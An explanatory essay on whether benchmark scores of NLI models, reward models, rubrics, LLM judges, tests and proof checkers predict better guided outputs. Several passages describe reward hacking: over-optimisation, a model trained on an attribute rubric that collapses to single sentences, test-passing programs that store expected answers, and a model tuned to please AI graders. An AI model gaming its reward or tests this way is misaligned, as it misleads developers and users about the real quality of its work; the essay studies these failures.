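Even a very capable judge can't tell from the request and the reply alone whether an agent's backup exists. A developer can look for the backup, or run the code, and add the result to the premise. But once the premise includes "All 40 tests passed", it takes no skill to infer that the code passes its tests, because running them has already shown that.

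The neutral label is still worth keeping. Suppose the agent's log has no record of a backup and the hypothesis is "The user can recover the deleted photos." A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess, but one that can answer "neutral" can report that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A neutral result should be a reason for an agent to stop and check before deleting something.

### Construct validity

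The objection is about what a test score is evidence for. Psychologists call this construct validity, and they needed the idea because they study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and define it as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the property it is meant to measure.

They separate the property a benchmark is meant to measure from the task, the scoring method and the claims researchers make about the results. GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. To make a claim about reasoning in general, researchers need to argue that school problems are a good sample of it.

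To find out how often researchers supply such arguments, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected those that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the resulting 445 papers. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is.

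Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the property, including what it leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose test items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the test items in training.
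6. Use statistics to compare models, and allow for disagreement among human raters.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they reflect the intended property.
8. Justify the choice of task and scoring method, and show why the benchmark matters in practice.

SNLI and MNLI are older than the conference papers in the review, but the checklist applies to them too. They now do well on several points because other researchers have studied them, and a developer choosing an NLI benchmark today knows a great deal about its flaws. Gururangan and colleagues measured how far a classifier could get without the premise, the kind of control the second recommendation calls for. McCoy and colleagues used HANS to find what caused the errors, and ChaosNLI recorded how 100 people labelled each doubtful pair.

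The property claimed for NLI is harder to define. At its narrowest, it is the ability to predict how typical readers will label a pair of sentences. Williams and colleagues hoped NLI would measure language understanding. A developer who uses an NLI model as a guide assumes it can tell better outputs from worse ones. One accuracy figure often has to support all three claims. That figure also combines several components that Bean and colleagues would want measured separately, including knowledge of words, knowledge of the world and the convention that both sentences describe the same scene.

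The choice of test items limits what the scores can predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. The NLI datasets have a similar bias because workers wrote each hypothesis to go with its premise, while the sentences of a story aren't written as pairs to compare. The benchmarks also contain no requests with replies, no programs and no logs of an agent's actions. The scores therefore provide almost no direct evidence about most of the uses above, though leaving this material out was reasonable for a test of inference between sentences.

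The weakest step is inferring from a model's benchmark score that it will guide outputs well. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the results to logical reasoning. MNLI is similarly a decent test of how readers judge pairs of sentences from its genres. Using it to choose a model for guiding outputs goes beyond what it tests, and requires separate evidence that models with higher scores produce better guided outputs. Falke and colleagues looked for this in news summaries and found only a loose connection.

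Even a close connection could mislead. Kearns analysed a large collection of benchmark results and found that the "capabilities" extracted by standard statistical methods are often proxies for model size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, including NLI, as Madaan and colleagues found. If models with higher MNLI scores turned out to be better guides, the reason might be their skill at inference or just their size. Comparing models of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

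## What another task would have to show before it could guide generation

Mersinias and Mahowald suggest that researchers try other tasks alongside NLI, but warn that a more complex task could slow generation further. Their own filters were already slow, because GPT-J often needed several attempts to write one sentence that passed the check for entailment or contradiction. But speed is probably the easier problem. A developer who replaces NLI with another task could still repeat the main mistake of assuming that a guide with a good benchmark score will improve the outputs.

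### Six requirements

Before relying on a new guide, a developer should be able to show six things.

1. The guide has a stated standard and scope. "This guide improves quality" is too vague to be wrong. "This guide lowers the share of unsupported sentences in one-paragraph news summaries" could turn out to be false, so someone can test it. A first test is whether two people who have read the standard label the same outputs the same way.

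2. The guide is accurate on outputs from the language model it will guide. One of Goyal and Durrett's checkers was nearly perfect on artificial mistakes but did much worse on those of a real paraphrasing program. To test this, people should label a few hundred of the generator's outputs without seeing the guide's scores, and then compare.

3. Selecting with the guide produces better outputs than simpler methods do. The obvious ones are choosing at random, choosing by length and using the generator's own ranking. People should judge the results, or the developer should use a measure that played no part in the selection. Falke and colleagues found that only one of their five NLI models clearly beat the summarizer's own ranking, which costs nothing extra.

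4. The gains survive stronger selection. Picking the best of four candidates exposes far fewer of a guide's mistakes than picking the best of a thousand, or training on its scores for thousands of updates. The developer should repeat the comparison at several strengths, up to the one they plan to use.

5. Qualities that the guide doesn't score hold up. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, their model refused to answer most questions. A developer should list such qualities in advance, for example length, refusals and variety, and measure them before and after.

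6. The cost is acceptable. A guide competes with other uses of the same time and money, such as a larger generator, so a fair test gives each option the same budget.

How much each requirement matters depends on how the guide is used. A developer who filters outputs one at a time can worry less about strong selection than one who trains on the guide's scores, because filtering puts little optimization pressure on the guide.

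### One filter, two generators

Suppose a filter catches half of a language model's bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Its value depends on how often the model writes bad outputs in the first place. If *b* is the share of all outputs that are bad, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

(0.5 × *b*) / (0.5 × *b* + 0.9 × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from a weak generator and 1,000 from a strong one.

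| | Weak generator (30% bad) | Strong generator (2% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected | 150 | 10 |
| Good outputs rejected | 70 | 98 |
| Bad share of accepted outputs | 19% | 1.1% |
| Good share of rejected outputs | 32% | 91% |

The filter rejects about one good output for every two bad ones from the weak generator, but nearly ten good outputs for every bad one from the strong generator. Rejecting that many good outputs could still be worthwhile for drug doses, where a single error can kill someone, but probably not for sentences in a story.

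If the system writes a replacement for each rejected output, the user still gets an answer, and the main drawback is the extra time. The weak generator then needs about 1.28 attempts per accepted output, and the strong one needs about 1.12. If later attempts are no better or worse than the first, the share of accepted outputs that are bad stays at 19% for the weak generator and 1.1% for the strong one.

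The calculation probably overstates the filter's benefit in the second case, because it assumes that a strong generator's errors are as easy to catch as a weak one's. A better model presumably no longer makes the obvious ones. If the filter caught only 20% of the errors that remain, the share of bad outputs would fall from 2% to 1.8%.

Mersinias and Mahowald's guess that more capable models would benefit less from their filters is therefore plausible even if the filters work as intended. Evidence that a guide helps one generator may not hold for another, so a developer who replaces the generator needs to test the guide again, even if the guide hasn't changed.

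### Whether a guide's benchmark score predicts better outputs

Most of the evidence on this question comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. To build one, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, along with a record of which answer people preferred. The reward model learns to give each answer a single score *r*, so that the estimated probability that people prefer the first answer is

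e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%.

Two papers seem to disagree about whether a reward model's benchmark score is useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, tended to produce worse language models when used for training. But *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its own test brought larger gains in code and mathematics. The results may differ because the second comes from using reward models to rerank outputs rather than to train a language model.

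In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 requests, and for most of them a reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four. They then had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Across the reward models, the benchmark score and the average result on these tests correlated at 0.87.

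This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for NLI benchmarks, but it has limits. The 113 reward models ranged from poor to very good, and a benchmark can separate poor models from very good ones without helping anyone choose between the top two. Larger reward models also scored higher on the benchmark, so size may explain part of the correlation, as Kearns found with other benchmarks. Most of the tests have answers that a program can check, and the correlation may be weaker for tasks like writing warm emails or giving good advice.

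For training, the benchmark score was only a rough guide. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the model to about the same level as direct training.

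Compatibility with the training setup mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model than Tulu, or was trained on different kinds of requests than those used in the PPO training. Some of the highest scorers on the benchmark barely helped. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

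### Why an accurate guide can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model tends to write three kinds of answer, and a guide ranks them correctly with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A reranker will pick the best one every time. In training, however, the scores are so close together that the language model changes very slowly.

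Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores "reward variance" and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The variance also depends on the language model, because only answers the model is likely to write count toward it. A guide that separates one model's typical answers well may give another model's answers nearly identical scores.

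To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences. The table shows four of the reward models used for training, including one they made by compressing the true scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Guide | Accuracy on Pythia's own outputs | Accuracy on outputs from a public dataset | Reward variance |
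|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate guide led to much slower improvement than less accurate ones. For the first couple of rounds of training, one imperfect guide worked better than the uncompressed true scores. After one round, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six guides, one of which the researchers designed to make this point, so their exact values mean little.

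The two accuracy columns matter more for choosing a guide. A developer who tested the first three guides only on the public dataset would rank the first last, although it was the most accurate of the three on Pythia's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that guides with high accuracy on the public dataset and low accuracy on Pythia's outputs worked poorly for training the model.

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate guide is always the best choice for reranking. In one experiment, the guide with the largest spread in its scores produced the largest gain in its own score, but the true score did not rise to match because the guide was inaccurate.

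### Better answers without reading the question

A guide can improve outputs without doing what its developer thinks it does. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem in four mathematics tests and used a reward model to choose one. They then repeated the selection without the problem, so the reward model received only the solutions.

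| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 |
| Best of 16, problem included | 66.5 |
| Best of 16, problem removed | 66.1 |

About four-fifths of the gain remained when the problem was removed. This test parallels the classifiers that guessed NLI labels from the hypothesis alone, and it is a simple control for any guide meant to judge whether an answer fits a request. The reward model did use the problem when it was available, because changing the numbers in it altered the scores considerably. But the model could apparently achieve most of the gain by checking whether a solution was internally consistent.

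This matters little in mathematics tests, because a sound solution usually also solves the right problem. It would matter more for the customer who asks about returning faulty shoes and gets a clear, accurate answer about ordinary returns.

In the same experiment, the average was 66.2 with four candidates and only 0.3 points higher with 16, so generating the other 12 solutions took more compute for little gain. These results come from one small reward model. The researchers found that other reward models were similarly insensitive to missing questions, but newer ones may behave differently.

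### When stronger selection makes outputs worse

Over-optimisation is the point at which raising a guide's score further makes outputs worse by the standard that matters. It happens because a candidate's score reflects both its real quality and the guide's error. The highest scorer among four candidates is probably one of the better ones, but among 10,000, a few bad candidates will have large errors in their favour, and a search for the highest score will find them.

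Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected outputs with the smaller ones. For reranking, the gain in true score followed the curve

gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity *d* measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator normally writes. For the best of *n* candidates,

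*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Candidates | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The guide's own score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to find the peak. Most of the benefit comes early. Increasing the number of candidates about ninefold, from 16 to 148, adds 0.10, and any increase beyond that does harm. Reinforcement learning showed a similar rise and fall but followed a slightly different formula.

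Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2025. When they trained for long enough on an imperfect guide, the true score levelled off early and sometimes fell. They note that this is why developers commonly stop training after a few rounds.

Over-optimisation makes outputs worse, so a gap between the guide's results and people's judgements is not enough to show it. Nie and colleagues' detector overestimated how much reranking had improved BlenderBot's replies, but they had still improved.

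Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) ran into a clear case of this in *ACTG-ARL*. They wanted a small language model to write realistic biology abstracts without revealing the private texts it had learned from. Each request listed eight attributes, such as the field, the organism and the type of experiment. A second language model identified these attributes in the finished abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

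Training raised this share, but the texts soon stopped resembling real abstracts, which average about 300 tokens. One output, a single sentence about memory and synaptic plasticity in fruit flies, matched all eight attributes. One of these was that the text should mention no specific disease, which is easier to satisfy in a shorter text.

The rubric had no item for being an abstract, presumably because everything the model wrote before this training was one. Adding an item for length might have prevented this particular failure, but training could then have exploited some other gap. Hu and colleagues instead gave the model good examples to imitate. They generated several abstracts per request before reinforcement learning began, kept the one that matched the most attributes, and trained on both objectives at once:

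total loss = reinforcement learning loss + γ × imitation loss

The weight γ starts high and falls steadily. The resulting model matched nearly as many attributes as the model that wrote single sentences, and its texts stayed close to real abstracts. The researchers could see both the failure and the fix only because they measured resemblance to real abstracts separately from the reward.

There are anecdotal signs that the problem persists in the newest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A commentator's impression doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

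### How the main alternatives compare

Five kinds of guide already do some of what developers once hoped NLI models would do. The table roughly assesses each one against the six requirements.

| Requirement | Preference reward models | Rubrics and checklists | Language models as judges | Executable tests | Proof checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard and scope | Partly | Yes | Depends on the instructions | Yes, for the tested cases | Yes, for the formal statement |
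| Accurate on this generator | Varies widely | Depends on who checks the items | Varies widely | Yes, for the tested cases | Yes |
| Better than simple methods | Some evidence | Some evidence | Some evidence | Yes, where good tests exist | Yes |
| Survives stronger selection | Only up to a point | Failed in one case until repaired | Little evidence | Depends on the tests | Yes |
| Other qualities hold up | Little evidence | Failed in one case until repaired | Little evidence | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
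| Cost | Low per score | Moderate | Often high | Low to run, but someone must write them | Low to run, but formal proofs are hard to write |

**Preference reward models** have the best evidence linking benchmark scores to better outputs, at least for reranking. Their main weakness is a vague standard, since a preference can reflect accuracy, tone, length or anything else that people noticed. The results can be uneven. On RewardBench 2, the top model in 2025 picked the good answer 98.4% of the time when the other three were off topic or unresponsive. It did so only 66.3% of the time when the request included a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", which a one-line program can check perfectly.

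Many reward models also become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a review of the evidence on reasoning tasks by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025). They warn that a reward model's accuracy may not predict its results in reranking or training, and recommend testing reward models the way developers intend to use them.

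Rubrics and checklists do better on the first requirement because anyone can read the items and object to them. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the answers that Li, Wang and colleagues obtained with their checklist of facts, but answers in their main experiment also became much longer, so a comparison with answers chosen for length alone would have been useful. A rubric can also fail when it leaves out something that everyone took for granted, as the fruit fly abstract shows.

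Someone, or some model, also has to decide whether an output satisfies each item. A clear rubric doesn't make that decision accurate.

**Language models as judges** can apply almost any standard that a developer can describe. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in mathematics, while the top reward model scored 77.6%. On off-topic answers, Gemini scored 80.5% and the reward model scored 98.4%. Since neither kind of guide is better at everything, a developer could reasonably use both. Liu and colleagues report that models that write a critique before giving a score usually choose better among candidates than models of the same origin that give only a score.

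Judges can disagree even on questions that sound easy. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) had three judges read answers from two small models and decide whether each answer refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed only 77% of the time. If every question had a right answer, one of the two was wrong in each disagreement, so their average accuracy was at most 88.5%. Some answers were probably borderline, but that is a problem with the standard and would affect a guide just as much.

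Speed is a bigger obstacle for judges than for reward models, because writing a critique takes time. Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which a fast guide handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a slower one. Suppose a language model takes 50 times as long to judge an output as a quick check does. If the quick check settles 90% of cases, the average time per output is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units instead of 50. The cascade still keeps any mistakes that the fast guide makes confidently.

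**Executable tests** give a clear pass or fail, and developers use them widely to train models to write code and reason, but they catch errors only in the cases they cover. The function from earlier that returns the middle item of a list without sorting it would pass every test whose list is already in order. Human programmers may rarely write a function that passes the tests and fails elsewhere, but training rewards any program that passes, including one that stores the expected answers. Tests also don't measure whether another person could read or maintain the code.

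The filter calculation has a further consequence here. Developers often use tests on problems that a language model rarely solves, and then wrongly accepted answers matter much more than wrongly rejected ones. Suppose 1% of attempted solutions are correct. If the tests accept every correct solution but also 1% of the incorrect ones, then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

so about half of the accepted solutions are wrong. Sampling more attempts makes it likelier that one will pass, but doesn't raise this share.

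Proof checkers, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, come closest to meeting the requirement about stronger selection. Apart from bugs in the checker, an accepted proof is correct however many attempts came before it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what the person meant. For instance, if it contains an assumption that nothing can satisfy, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Deciding whether the formal statement matches the informal one requires comparing their meanings, which the checker can't do.

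The larger limitation of both tests and checkers, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that most requests have no accessible right answer or exact specification. They also note that a pass or fail at the end gives little guidance on the steps before it. Reward models that score each step can provide that guidance, and they often help select solutions. But in training, their noisier scores are easier to exploit, and rewarding only the final result can work better.

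### A hard case: choosing between research proposals

Nobody can run a program to find out which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. If the models could, they might help choose among the many ideas that other models now generate.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

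At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, the team also required a difference of at least two points between the proposals. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

This selection made the labels more reliable, but it limited them to 92 pairs where a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. A guide would also have to choose between proposals that seem about equally good, where the researchers' own preferences were close to random and it isn't clear what would make a choice correct.

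The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, narrowly above chance, but only with a lot of reasoning. At its lowest effort setting, it scored 48%. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little.

Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the rubric told them not to focus on. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals.

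A guide with 60% accuracy would make one more correct choice in ten than a coin flip would, and only on clear-cut pairs. That accuracy figure also assumes the researchers' judgments were right. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection has some merit, because the researchers' scores are informed first impressions. They had 90 minutes for each group of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion.

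Peer review is another source of labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labels them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The set is much larger than TASTE, but the reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so a proposal alone may not contain what led to its score.

A better standard for a guide's choices would be how the research turns out. But much safety research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so a developer could wait years to find out.
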